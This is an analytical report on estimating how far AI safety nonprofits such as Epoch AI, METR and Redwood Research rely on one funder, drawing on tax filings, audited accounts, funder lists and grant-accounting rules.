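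Social-welfare organizations, a legal form suited to groups that mainly lobby, have to disclose even less. Since 2020 they have been allowed to leave contributors' names off the returns they send to the IRS, though they must keep the names in their own records. An AI policy group with a charity and a lobbying arm may therefore follow different rules for each.

According to the IRS instructions, everything on a public charity's Schedule B except names and addresses, including the contribution amounts, is open to inspection unless it would clearly identify the contributor. Charities must make their three most recent returns available. A researcher who asked for one with its schedules could in principle receive a list reading "contributor 1, $6,000,000; contributor 2, $1,500,000". Dividing the top entry by total revenue would give the largest contributor's share for that year without identifying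 them.

Few people do this, probably because the usual sources don't include the list. The IRS leaves Schedule B out of its public dataset for charities that file Form 990 or 990-EZ. The copies on GuideStar, a website many donors use to look up charities, also lacked it, according to Adler & Colvin's *Exempt Organizations Can Redact Donor-Identifying Information from IRS Form 990 Schedule B* (2015). A charity might also argue that an amount identifies the giver, for example if it matches a grant the funder has announced.

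Even a complete Schedule B would name only the payers and leave the donors behind them unidentified.

### What the confidential lists show

Duquette, Kanter and Karol could use the unredacted lists because Karol worked at the US Treasury. Their data for 2023 cover about 210,000 public charities and nearly all the Schedule B lists filed that year. Coverage for 2010, the first year they studied, is only about half because many charities still filed on paper.

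The lists give donors' names as plain text, without tax numbers. Duquette and colleagues therefore trained a program to use the words in each donor's name to classify it as an individual, a company, a government or a foundation. The program was right for about 95% of donors whose type they already knew, and they checked the largest donors by hand. They had to put donor-advised funds in the same category as foundations, because names often don't distinguish the two.

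Charities reported $474 billion in large gifts for 2023. Governments gave 44% of it, foundations and donor-advised funds 32%, companies 14%, and individuals, including estates, 7%. Duquette and colleagues conclude that most large gifts from rich people pass through a foundation or a donor-advised fund first, so the 7% understates their giving. Schedule A has the same problem.

Gifts of $1 million or more made up at least 70% of the dollars on the lists for every type of donor. Among companies, foundations and individuals, only about 2% of the pairings of a donor with a charity involved that much. A separate database of fundraising records includes gifts too small for Schedule B. In 2023, only 0.36% of its donor–charity pairings came to more than $5,000, but they accounted for 83% of the dollars.

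These totals are strong evidence that US charities as a whole rely on large gifts. They don't show whether the typical charity relies on one giver, because ten donors of $1 million add as much to the totals as one donor of $10 million. The researchers also didn't publish the average share of a charity's funding that comes from its largest funder.

The national figures are also a poor guide to AI safety. METR's official category is science and technology research, and governments supplied 79% of the large gifts to science and technology charities, while foundations and donor-advised funds supplied 15%. AI safety organizations depend much more on philanthropy. Among charities with assets under $1 million, 28% of the money on the lists came from donors that the researchers couldn't classify, usually because the charity hadn't given the IRS a name.

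Someone with the same access could calculate what share of each AI safety charity's funding comes from its largest funder, for a list of such charities. They would need to match different spellings of the same name and decide which payers to count as one funder, but the data would already include the amounts.

### Looking for the recipient in funders' returns

An outsider can recover some of the missing names from the funders' tax returns. Private foundations list the grants they paid on Form 990-PF, which is public. Public charities, including the sponsors of donor-advised funds, report their grants to a US organization on Schedule I if they gave it more than $5,000. A researcher can search these returns for an AI safety organization, add up what each funder gave it, and divide the largest total by the revenue on the organization's own return.

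Suppose an organization has revenue of $10 million, and the search finds $4 million from a family's foundation and $1 million from a donor-advised fund sponsor. The source of the other $5 million is unknown. The family's share is at least 40%. It could be 90% if family members gave the remaining $5 million personally, and 100% if the donor-advised fund was also theirs. Each additional grant found from an unrelated payer lowers the upper limit.

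The method works best with Schedule A. In the $20 million example, an outsider couldn't tell whether the excess of $11.6 million came from one donor or 21. If a private foundation's returns show $12 million in grants to the institute over the same five years, that foundation accounts for the entire excess. No other capped donor can then have given more than 2%, and the foundation was the largest funder unless a government or public charity gave more.

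Public tax filings don't always show who paid whom. Individuals' tax returns are private, and a company that gives money directly doesn't publish a list of grants with its taxes. US charities report grants to foreign groups on Schedule F, which shows the region and the amount but usually not the recipient's name, so searching by recipient works badly for British organizations. A donor-advised fund sponsor's Schedule I lists the sponsor as the giver and doesn't identify the donor whose account the money came from.

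Host charities cause another kind of error. A funder supporting AI Safety Camp would probably list the Camp's host, Ashgro, so searching for the Camp by name would find nothing. Counting every grant to Ashgro as the Camp's would include other projects' money. Funders and recipients may also use different financial years, and a recipient may record a multi-year grant all at once while the funder lists each payment as it is made.

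### Audited accounts

Larger nonprofits often hire an independent accountant to audit their financial statements, and the notes to those statements sometimes contain the figure that the tax return lacks. US accounting rules require an organization to disclose a concentration, such as heavy reliance on one contributor, if it exposes the organization to severe disruption in the near term. A donor's loyalty doesn't exempt the organization, because it must treat the loss of any contributor as reasonably possible.

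A note on donor concentration in audited accounts might read "two donors provided 64% of contributions", usually without naming them. The larger donor then supplied at least 32% and less than 64%, so the organization may or may not be dependent at the 50% threshold. A note about a single donor shows whether it was dependent that year, provided the reader checks what the percentage measures, because some notes describe contributions and others describe grants promised but not yet paid.

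Form 990 doesn't reproduce these notes. Partnership on AI's 2024 return reports the same revenue as its audited accounts, $9,023,889, and includes the auditors' note on income taxes because Schedule D has a space for it. The form has no space for a note on donor concentration, so a reader needs the audited statements. Some organizations post them. California also requires most charities with revenue of $2 million or more to have an audit and make it available to the public, which is useful because many AI safety groups are based there.

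An audit of a host charity is less helpful. In 2022, a note on concentration in the accounts of the Players Philanthropy Fund, which hosted FAR.AI, would have covered the Fund's donors as a whole, so FAR.AI could have had a single backer without this appearing in the note.

### UK charity accounts

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, publishes the full accounts of all but the smallest charities online. Charities have ten months after the end of their financial year to submit them. Like Form 990, the accounts divide income into donations, earnings from charitable activities and investments, but they also include notes.

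The most useful note in a charity's accounts is often the one on restricted funds, which the charity may spend only on a purpose the donor has specified. The note lists how much money came into and went out of each significant fund during the year. Many charities name these funds after the donor, although they don't have to. If a charity with an income of £3 million reports £1.2 million coming into a fund named after one foundation, that foundation supplied at least 40% of its income. The true share may be higher, because the foundation could also have given unrestricted money, which the charity would normally combine with other donations.

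UK funders' accounts can also help trace grants. A British charity that makes grants generally has to name the institutions that received significant grants, either in its accounts or in a separate published list. Companies that aren't charities disclose much less. Small ones have been able to leave their profit and loss account out of the public record, and when they do, an outsider can't find even the total income needed to calculate each funder's share.

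## What do organizations publish about their own funders?

Many AI safety organizations thank their donors on a web page. The law doesn't regulate these pages, so an organization can itemize every large gift, list names alone, or publish nothing. If a page omits the amounts, readers can't use it to calculate what share of the organization's funding came from its largest funder.

### Epoch AI's itemized list

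Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with the month of each and the amount of all but one. The earliest entry is from June 2022. By October 2026 the listed amounts totaled $50.06 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $47.85 million, or 95.6%.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96 million | None | 100% |
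| 2023 | $7.11 million | $0.10 million | 98.6% |
| 2024 | $4.13 million | $0.08 million | 98.1% |
| 2025 | $8.57 million | $1.39 million | 86.1% |
| 2026, to October | $26.07 million | $0.65 million | 97.6% |

The other donors gave much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000, Jaan Tallinn $600,000 and Likith Govindaiah $400,000, and no other donor's listed gifts total more than $200,000. Coefficient's share dipped in 2025 mostly because of three gifts that January totaling $1.2 million. Without them, it would have been 98%.

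Epoch's list is unusually good at identifying the person behind a payment. It names Tallinn as the donor of $600,000 that came through a donor-advised fund, and Leopold Aschenbrenner as the donor of $200,000 that came through Manifund. Schedule B would normally name only the charity that sent the money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund entry still combines money from two donors. Dustin Moskovitz gave $542,000 of the $646,000, and Tallinn gave the rest. If all of Coefficient's grants to Epoch also came from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple supplied 96.7% of the listed money since 2022 and 99.6% of it in 2026.

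The $70,000 cut-off leaves out smaller gifts, but these can hardly change whether Epoch counts as dependent at the 50% threshold. For Coefficient's share to fall below half, Epoch would need more than $45.6 million in unlisted money from other sources, which would take over 650 gifts of just under $70,000. The missing entry, a December 2025 grant from Schmidt Sciences for a pilot project, would have to exceed $7 million to bring Coefficient's share below half even for that year. The same cut-off would be much more misleading for a small group. If a group got $100,000 from one donor and $20,000 from each of ten others, its list would name only the first donor, who gave a third of the money.

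Fees are a bigger gap, because Epoch names its larger clients but not what they paid. Those clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, two investment firms and several public bodies. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. The 95.6% covers only listed donations, so Coefficient's share of total revenue must be lower. About $3.1 million of unlisted income since 2022 would bring it below the 90% threshold, and fees could plausibly come to that much. Epoch states that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Taken literally, this means that its other income is smaller than its donations, so if small gifts are negligible, Coefficient's share of the total is between 48% and 96%.

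The list also doesn't show what period each grant covers. Coefficient's grant of October 2026 was $22.7 million, almost half of everything it has given Epoch. If the grant covers three years, it provides about $7.6 million a year, a little less than the main grant of 2025. If it covers one year, Epoch is about to become a much larger organization. Spreading the grant over three years lowers Coefficient's share for 2026 only from 98% to 94%, because the other donors gave so little.

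### METR's list of names

METR names more than a dozen supporters but gives no amounts. They include seven foundations (among them the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts), Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, the UK government's AI Security Institute and employees of the trading firm Jane Street. Coefficient Giving isn't named, but that is weak evidence that it gave nothing, because METR also thanks "many others".

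Even a list this long does not show what share of the money came from the largest funder. One supporter could have given 90% of it and each of the others a few thousand dollars.

METR may have reasons to withhold the amounts. Its staff sort information, including information about funding, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally restricted (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Some donors also prefer to keep the amounts they gave private.

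METR has disclosed the amount of one large award. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced in October 2024 that the Audacious Project, a group of donors, had raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR.

METR's tax return for 2024 shows revenue of $13.6 million. The Audacious Project's promise of $17 million was larger than that, so METR must have left at least $3.4 million of it for other years. The return doesn't show how much of the rest METR booked as income in 2024, so the Audacious Project's share of that year's revenue could have been anything from zero to nearly 100%. It would have reached 50% if METR had booked $6.8 million, or 40% of the promise.

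METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica, so the award was enough to pay for about two years of work at that level. The Audacious Project is therefore a major funder of METR, even though its share of METR's funding in any single year is unknown.

### Is a pool one funder?

The Audacious Project is housed at TED, the nonprofit best known for its conferences. Its members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. METR's announcement doesn't identify which members paid for Canary or how much each gave.

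Suppose METR booked $7.5 million of the award in 2024. If the pool counts as one funder, it supplied 55% of METR's revenue, and METR was dependent on it. If the money came equally from six members and each counts as a separate funder, each supplied 9%.

For estimating how much income METR could lose at once, the pool of six Audacious Project funders is better treated as one funder. If one of the six lost money or interest, the other five could continue, but the Audacious Project chooses a new set of grantees every year. METR therefore couldn't rely on a second award even if all six remained able and willing to give, and their funding would end at the same time unless some chose to continue on their own.

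Whether a pooled fund counts as one funder or several matters less when its grant is a small share of the recipient's revenue. Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, another pooled fund. The grant is under 6% of Partnership on AI's 2024 revenue, so the choice would change the result only if one of the fund's members was already close to the threshold.

### Rules about whose money to accept

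Some organizations also publish rules on accepting money from the AI industry. METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies, and it has become stricter about gifts from their employees. In *FYI*, a fundraising appeal posted the year after the Audacious award, METR was willing to accept gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

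That limit was high enough that employees of the companies METR evaluates could together have supplied 49% of its money, and many of them probably owned shares whose value might depend on the results of the evaluations. METR now refuses all gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. The *METR* page on the donation platform Every.org repeats this rule. The wording appears to cover donor-advised funds too, where the employee recommends the grant but a charity sends it.

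METR doesn't explain the change on either page. The rule makes its assessments easier to trust, but it could be expensive. Oliver Habryka wrote in late 2025 that it wouldn't surprise him if Anthropic's employees were trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. Even a tiny part of that would be a lot of money for METR, which spent $8.2 million in 2024.

FAR.AI accepts money from companies, within limits. It charges them for consulting, at market rates where practical, to avoid subsidizing them. Governments and nonprofits may get discounts or free help. According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI's 10% cap on revenue from for-profit AI developers also applies to money from charities acting on their behalf, so a company can't avoid the cap by paying through its foundation.

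FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for these developers. *We are committed to transparency* links to FAR.AI's tax returns but doesn't give the fraction or name any donors, so readers can't tell whether the rest of the revenue comes from one foundation or many.

Epoch does paid work for AI companies too, and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would. When choosing clients, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It doesn't state a limit on the share of its income that can come from clients.

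Partnership on AI has the most permissive approach. Technology companies helped found it, and its *Transparency and Governance* explains that every for-profit partner makes a yearly charitable contribution. Companies must give their main gifts as general support, and can't reserve them for a project or exchange them for services. The bylaws require equal numbers of board members from companies and from nonprofits, and the board doesn't decide the findings of individual projects.

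These rules make it harder for a company to buy a particular conclusion, but a company that dislikes the work can still withhold its contribution the following year.

### Support that isn't cash

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, other research and engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and companies charge for their models by the token. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens.

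METR acknowledged in *FYI* that it is "not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access from companies as an example. Several companies were providing access for research even when METR wasn't evaluating one of their models. A company that became unhappy with METR could withdraw this access, even if it had never funded METR.

Support like this may not appear on a tax return at all, because Form 990 excludes donated services from revenue even when the audited accounts include them. Schedule D has a line for the difference, where Partnership on AI entered zero for 2024. Free tokens are probably a donated service, so METR's $13.6 million of revenue is unlikely to include them.

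Including in-kind support could change the result a great deal. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million in cash revenue, including $4 million from its largest donor, and an AI company also gives it $6 million worth of free tokens. Counting the tokens lowers the donor's share from 40% to 25% and raises the company's from zero to 37.5%, which makes the company the largest funder.

The tokens are hard to value. The list price may be too high, since the evaluator might use far fewer if it had to pay, and the tokens probably cost the company less than it charges. Early access to an unreleased model has no list price, but may be what an evaluator most needs. One way to get a realistic value is to look at what similar groups spend when they have to pay. For example, Coefficient gave Epoch $600,000 in July 2026 for its computing budget. For most organizations, it is more sensible to report free access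 separately than to include it in the largest-funder share.

### Partnership on AI's percentages

Partnership on AI publishes its income by type of donor. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that 80% of its 2024 income came from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources. The next year's report, *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), shows 53% from companies and 47% from philanthropy.

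This is a very different mix from Epoch's or METR's. Companies must have given about $7.2 million of the organization's $9.0 million revenue in 2024, but we can't tell from this total how much each one gave. If the six companies that originally supported the organization had given all of it in equal shares, each would have supplied about 13% of the organization's revenue. One company could instead have given most of it, because the 45% ceiling from Schedule A applies to five years combined, not to 2024 alone.

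The change between the two years is also hard to interpret, because the 2025 report has percentages but no totals. The lower company share could mean that companies gave less or that philanthropic funders gave more. If revenue stayed at $9.0 million, company money fell from $7.2 million to $4.8 million. If company money stayed at $7.2 million, revenue rose to $13.6 million and philanthropic money grew about fivefold.

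The percentages for the two years may have different denominators. The 2024 figures include 6% from other sources, which roughly matches the investment and miscellaneous income on the tax return. The 2025 figures have no such category, so they may cover only contributions. If the 2024 figures were also limited to contributions, the company share for that year would be 85% instead of 80%, and the fall to 53% would be larger.

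The companies are also hard to count. Partnership on AI's list of partners for 2025 has separate entries for DeepMind, Google and Google.org, all of which belong to or were set up by the same corporate group. Partnership on AI itself treats Google and DeepMind as linked, because they share one board seat, and a researcher working from the thank-you pages should do the same. Most of the other partners are universities, charities and public bodies, and partners don't necessarily give money.

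### Lightcone's fundraising appeals

Lightcone Infrastructure runs an online forum and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California. It explains its finances in unusual detail when it asks the public for money. In late 2025 it reported about $3.2 million in venue revenue that year and about $3.1 million in donations.

Donations were therefore 49% of the total, so no donor could have supplied half of Lightcone's income without also renting the venue. The biggest payer that Lightcone identified with an amount was MATS, the training program for researchers. MATS was a customer rather than a donor, so anyone who looked only at donors would have missed it. It accounted for about $1.2 million, or 19% of Lightcone's income, and was about to move to its own building.

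The appeal also explains why money stopped coming, which a tax return doesn't. Lightcone says the Coefficient staff who evaluate it still think its work is probably very cost-effective, but can't recommend grants because of their funders' political and reputational concerns. Lightcone now relies mostly on private individuals. It told them it needed about $2 million to continue as before, and would probably close and start selling the venue if it raised less than $1.4 million.

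Organizations that publish appeals like this have an interest in making the need sound urgent, and the appeals can be vague where a researcher needs precision. Lightcone named 13 people who had either given money or strongly recommended that others give, without separating the two groups. It was more precise about an offer from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million of donations. The Fund would contribute at most $325,000, or 11% of the combined amount.

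### Who publishes and who doesn't

Organizations' own publications are often newer and more detailed than their filings. Partnership on AI published its 2025 income split in March 2026, four months after it signed its tax return for 2024. METR now mentions a small contract with the European Commission's AI Office, although METR's latest available return shows no fee income.

Nobody audits an organization's thank-you page, and the organization can change it at any time. The page may omit donors who asked for anonymity or whose names would be embarrassing. METR's old rule on employees' gifts is easy to find only because the fundraising appeal that contained it is still online.

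The organizations that publish their funders also have more reason than most to do so. Epoch, METR and FAR.AI all study AI companies' products and need the public to believe that they are independent. Organizations with many donors may be more eager to name them than organizations with one, which would make the field look less dependent on single funders than it is. Epoch is an exception, because its own list clearly shows its dependence on Coefficient.

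Very small projects are the most likely to be missing, since a two-person team living entirely on its first grant may not have a website. Public appeals overrepresent organizations that have just lost a major funder, because these are more likely to write one than organizations with three years of funding in reserve.

Published amounts are enough to calculate the largest funder's share for Epoch, but not for METR, FAR.AI, Partnership on AI or Lightcone. It is safer to start with a full list of organizations and record those that don't disclose enough as unknown, because leaving them out would amount to assuming that they resemble Epoch.

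## Why does the answer change with the year chosen?

Epoch AI's own list did not show whether its October 2026 grant of $22.7 million was for one year or several. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a three-year, $68 million renewal of Epoch's funding. A third of that is $22.7 million, so the October entry is probably the first yearly payment.

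Epoch's accounts may look quite different from its list. If the renewal has no conditions, US accounting rules require Epoch to book the whole $68 million when Coefficient promises it, leaving nothing from the grant to book in 2027 or 2028. If other donors give $1.4 million in 2027, as they did in 2025, Coefficient's share for 2027 would be 94% on Epoch's list and zero in its accounts.

### When a promise becomes income

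Most large US nonprofits use accrual accounting, so they record income when they become entitled to it, even if the cash hasn't arrived. An unconditional promise of three years' funding all counts as income in the year the donor makes it, with a small discount for payments that arrive later. The balance sheet may label some of the money as restricted to later years, but the revenue lines of Form 990 don't separate it out.

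A grant is conditional only if the agreement sets a barrier, such as a measurable target, and gives the donor the right to keep or take back the money if the recipient doesn't meet it. Having to send the funder a yearly report isn't a barrier. The recipient records a conditional grant as revenue as it meets the conditions, and any money that arrives earlier is a liability until then. A conditional promise that the donor hasn't yet paid doesn't appear on the balance sheet.

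Some smaller groups keep their books on a cash basis and record each payment when it arrives. A three-year grant paid in yearly installments then appears in three returns instead of one.

UK charities follow broadly similar rules. They book a grant once they are entitled to it, will probably receive it and can measure it, so they too can book a three-year grant in a single year. The main difference arises when the donor specifies that some of the money may be spent only in a later year. A UK charity generally waits until that year to book that money, while a US charity books it immediately and labels it restricted. The same grant could therefore appear as income in a single year in a US charity's accounts but be spread evenly over three years in a UK charity's.

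In May 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) recommended $23,648,000 over two years for MATS, a research training program, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*. That entry reproduces the funder's description, but the wiki marks it as having failed a source check. If the grant is unconditional, MATS raises $5 million a year from others, and this funder gives it nothing else, the funder's share of MATS's revenue would be 83% in 2025 and zero in 2026. Splitting the grant evenly between the two years gives 70% in both, which is much closer to how MATS would be paying its staff.

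Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". If the base is unconditional in the accounting sense, a US organization would record it as revenue at once. It would record the $52 million later, if at all. A requirement to hire a stated number of researchers would clearly be a barrier, but a need for more computing power is vaguer, and accountants might disagree about whether it is one.

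Coefficient is Resolution's only funder at the start, so its share of the first year's contributions is 100% under any rule. In the second year, if other donors give $20 million, Coefficient's share could range from zero if Resolution meets none of the conditions to 72% if it meets all of them. Successful hiring would therefore make Resolution look more dependent on Coefficient.

### Redwood Research's first four returns

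Redwood Research began in 2021. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists its contributions and spending since then, which can be compared with the grants that Open Philanthropy recorded.

| Year | Contributions | Open Philanthropy's grants | Share of contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90 million | $9.42 million | 68% | $2.3 million |
| 2022 | $11.97 million | $10.70 million | 89% | $12.8 million |
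| 2023 | $9.40 million | $8.30 million | 88% | $12.6 million |
| 2024 | $9,659 | None | 0% | $2.9 million |

The accounting rule is easiest to see in Redwood's 2022 accounts. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million for Redwood over 18 months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists a grant of $1,274,000 from Jaan Tallinn. These add up to $11,974,000, exactly what Redwood reported in contributions. So Redwood booked the whole 18-month grant in 2022, even though the money was meant to last into early 2024.

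Open Philanthropy's list shows two grants that count toward its share of Redwood's 2023 contributions. One was $5.3 million in general support, given in June, and the other was $3.0 million for Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley used by people from about 20 organizations. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* explains that the office was a Redwood project at the time. The two grants and $1,098,000 from Tallinn add up to $9,398,000, which again matches the return exactly. Counting only the general support grant gives a share of 56% and makes Redwood appear to have been quickly becoming less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

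The 56% therefore includes Constellation's $3.0 million in the denominator but not the numerator. Including it in both gives 88%, and excluding it from both gives 83%. All of this is inference, but two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The 2021 share is less certain. Open Philanthropy reports four grants totaling $9.42 million, while Good Ventures lists two totaling $8.79 million, presumably because another payer sent the rest. Counting only the grants Good Ventures lists would lower the share from 68% to 63%.

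Other donors gave $4.48 million that year. Future of Life Institute's *Redwood Research Group, Inc* (2023) lists $500,000 that was probably part of this total. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published that page in July 2023, but given the other known grants, the money can't have been part of Redwood's 2022 or 2023 contributions, and the 2024 contributions were far too small to include it. None of the donors who gave the rest can have given more than Open Philanthropy.

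The measure stops making sense in 2024, when Redwood's total revenue was $22,060 and contributions made up only 44% of it. Anyone who gave Redwood $5,000 that year supplied more than half of its contributions. But no donor can have supplied half of its total revenue, so by that measure Redwood counts as independent of every donor. Siviq, a website that scores nonprofits from their returns, puts Redwood's revenue growth in the 1st percentile and calculates that its top officer's pay was 1,462% of revenue.

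### Money that moved to Constellation

Redwood also passed on $5,095,655 in two grants in 2023, according to GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a database entry that wrongly calls Redwood a private foundation. The larger grant was about $4.9 million. Constellation became a separate charity that year and reported contributions of $4,895,655, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*. That is exactly $200,000 less than Redwood's total, so the larger grant must have gone to Constellation and accounted for all its contributions. The grant included $4,341,360 that Redwood had received for Constellation's use, along with other assets.

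In 2024 Redwood handed over another $679,955, made up of $250,000 in cash and $429,955 in improvements to the leased office.

These transfers make Redwood's spending hard to compare from year to year. The two grants made up about 40% of its reported spending in 2023. Excluding grants, spending fell from $7.5 million in 2023 to $2.2 million in 2024. Some of that fall must be because Constellation took over the cost of running the office. Redwood also had a smaller staff. Its 2023 return lists four technical employees who left between June and November.

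Constellation's accounts have the reverse problem. They list Redwood as the source of 82% of Constellation's first-year revenue, so a researcher who relied on the payer's name would conclude that Constellation depended on Redwood. But if Redwood's transfer included all of Open Philanthropy's $3.0 million, Open Philanthropy supplied just over half of Constellation's revenue that year.

### Did Redwood's donors leave?

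*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, treats the fall in Redwood's revenue from $10 million to $22,060 as a sign of fragility. It describes Redwood as rapidly spending its assets while contributions dwindled. It refers to "the donors who stopped giving", though it allows that a grant cycle may have ended.

The return shows that Redwood received no large unconditional grant in 2024. It probably wasn't holding conditional grant money either, because that would be recorded as a liability, and Redwood's liabilities at the end of the year were $63,221 in ordinary bills.

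Redwood's balance sheet looks much healthier than its revenue, though. Total assets fell by $5.4 million, but liabilities fell by $3.6 million, so its net assets fell by only $1.8 million. Assets and liabilities may both have fallen because Redwood handed Constellation the office lease, which would have removed an asset and a liability together. Redwood's cash and savings rose from $5.6 million to $6.1 million, enough for two more years at the 2024 level of spending.

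In 2024, Redwood spent $2.9 million more than it took in, but its net assets fell by only $1.8 million. The $1,099,065 difference appears on the return as a "Book/tax gaap adjustment", with no further explanation, and no accountant had audited the figures. If the whole adjustment were donations that belonged in 2024, Redwood's income that year would have been about $1.1 million, still well below its spending. In a year with almost no other income, an adjustment that large could determine who counts as the largest funder, so the zero for 2024 is even less reliable than it first seems.

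It isn't clear why nobody made Redwood a large new grant. Redwood may not have needed one, because it had booked its 2022 grant in full, received another $5.3 million in 2023, and become a much smaller organization. Or it may have asked and Open Philanthropy said no. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, left Redwood's board in November 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, left it in August 2024. People leave boards for many reasons, so these departures are only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was withdrawing its support.

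Later funding makes a permanent departure very unlikely. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving then announced that two of its grantmakers had recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The announcement doesn't make clear whether this includes the $36 million, so adding the two figures could double-count. The $70 million alone comes to $35 million a year, about 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024.

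So the 2024 return is poor evidence that Redwood had lost its main donor, and no evidence that it had stopped depending on one. The essay is right that a few large grants can make a nonprofit's revenue fall almost to zero from one year to the next. But this would happen to any organization that recorded all of a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year, even if its funder still supported it.

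### Pooling, spreading and dividing by spending

A researcher can reduce the effect of the year in several ways. Each of them changes Redwood's figures differently.

| Open Philanthropy's share | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of contributions, as booked | 68% | 89% | 88% | 0% |
| Of contributions, three years pooled | n/a | n/a | 81% | 89% |
| Of contributions, spread over 18 months | 68% | 74% | 88% | 83% |
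| Of spending | 402% | 84% | 66% | 0% |

**Pooling** means adding up several years of grants and contributions before dividing. For 2021 to 2023, Open Philanthropy's grants total $28.42 million out of $35.27 million in contributions, or 81%. Leaving Constellation's grant out of the numerator but not the denominator would give 72%, and the same mistake produced the 56% figure. For 2022 to 2024, the pooled share is 89%. The choice of years still matters, but the share now ranges from 81% to 89% instead of from zero to 89%.

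Pooling several years requires only tax returns and a list of grants, so it is the most practical method for comparing many organizations. Three years is a reasonable minimum because many grants last two or three years. Five would be safer for longer grants and would match the period that Schedule A covers, but it would exclude most new groups, including Redwood, which had only four returns by late 2026.

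Pooling many years also hides change, so a group that stopped relying on its main funder two years ago could still look dependent on it. One very large grant can also dominate the total. If Redwood booked the $36 million in 2025 and received nothing else that year, Coefficient's share for 2021 to 2025 would be 90%, and that grant alone would make up about half of the pooled money.

**Spreading** assigns each grant to the months it was meant to pay for. This comes closest to showing whose money an organization was living on, but funders don't always publish how long a grant is meant to last. Open Philanthropy did so only for the 2022 grant. The figures in the table are calculated as if every gift to Redwood, from any donor, lasted 18 months from the middle of the year in which Redwood booked it. They leave out the $3.0 million that went to Constellation.

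With those assumptions, Open Philanthropy supplied 83% of Redwood's money in 2024, when its booked share was zero. The result doesn't depend much on the guess about grant terms. Applying the same term to every grant, anywhere from one to three years, gives a 2024 share between 82% and 87%, because the money left over from earlier years also came mostly from Open Philanthropy. The guess would matter a lot more for an organization whose main funder had changed.

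Dividing grants by the recipient's spending works badly if each grant is still counted entirely in the year it was awarded, because a new denominator doesn't change which year the grants are counted in. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to Redwood were four times what Redwood spent that year, and its share in 2024 is still zero.

Comparing grants with spending is more useful over a longer period. From 2021 to 2024, Redwood spent $24.8 million on everything except grants to others. Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood over those years, excluding the one for Constellation, came to $25.4 million. Open Philanthropy therefore gave slightly more than the full cost of Redwood's own work, and other donors' money in effect went into savings or on to Constellation. The 81% share of contributions doesn't show this.

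For most organizations, a three-year pooled share is the best single figure, shown with the yearly shares so readers can see any change. Spreading multi-year grants over the years they cover is worth the extra work where the funder has published the terms.

The choice of year matters even more in a study of many organizations. Suppose 30 groups each get 80% of their money from the same funder through three-year grants, which they record in full as income in the first year. Ten groups renew their grants each year, and each group's other income is spread evenly across the three years. In any single year, the funder would supply 92% of the income of ten groups and none of the income of the other twenty. A researcher who looked at only one year's accounts would wrongly conclude that two-thirds of the groups did not depend on this funder.

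## What share of AI safety organizations depends on a single funder?

Nobody appears to have published this figure. Senior people in the field have said that dependence on one funder is common, and funding totals from donors set a lower limit on how common it can be. But no published survey seems to have asked AI safety organizations what share of their income came from their largest funder. Public records allow a rough estimate for twelve organizations, and between six and ten of them got at least half their money from one source. Those twelve were included because they had usable records, so the proportion may be quite different in the field as a whole.

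### What surveys have asked

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on extreme risks, surveyed the attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to this. The answers do not show who paid for the respondents' own work. The organizers asked for opinions about where money and staff should go, including whether the community should direct "more or less resources" towards particular risks and which sub-fields most needed significantly more. The other questions covered the chance of human extinction or disempowerment and when AI that can do most jobs will arrive.

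The organizers also reported that people at the event broadly agreed the field was short of talent rather than funding. That isn't evidence about dependence either, because an organization can have plenty of money and get all of it from one donor.

An earlier survey had the same limits. The organizers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum asked 54 AI safety experts what talent the field lacked most, how it should relate to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), and "What infrastructure does AI safety need?" Nineteen answered. The 54 included staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, which don't depend on grants. Both surveys also counted people rather than organizations, so an institute with three respondents would have counted three times.

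The collapse of FTX in 2022 also led to a survey of effective altruists, but it covered their satisfaction with the movement and any concerns the crisis had given them about its organizations and leaders.

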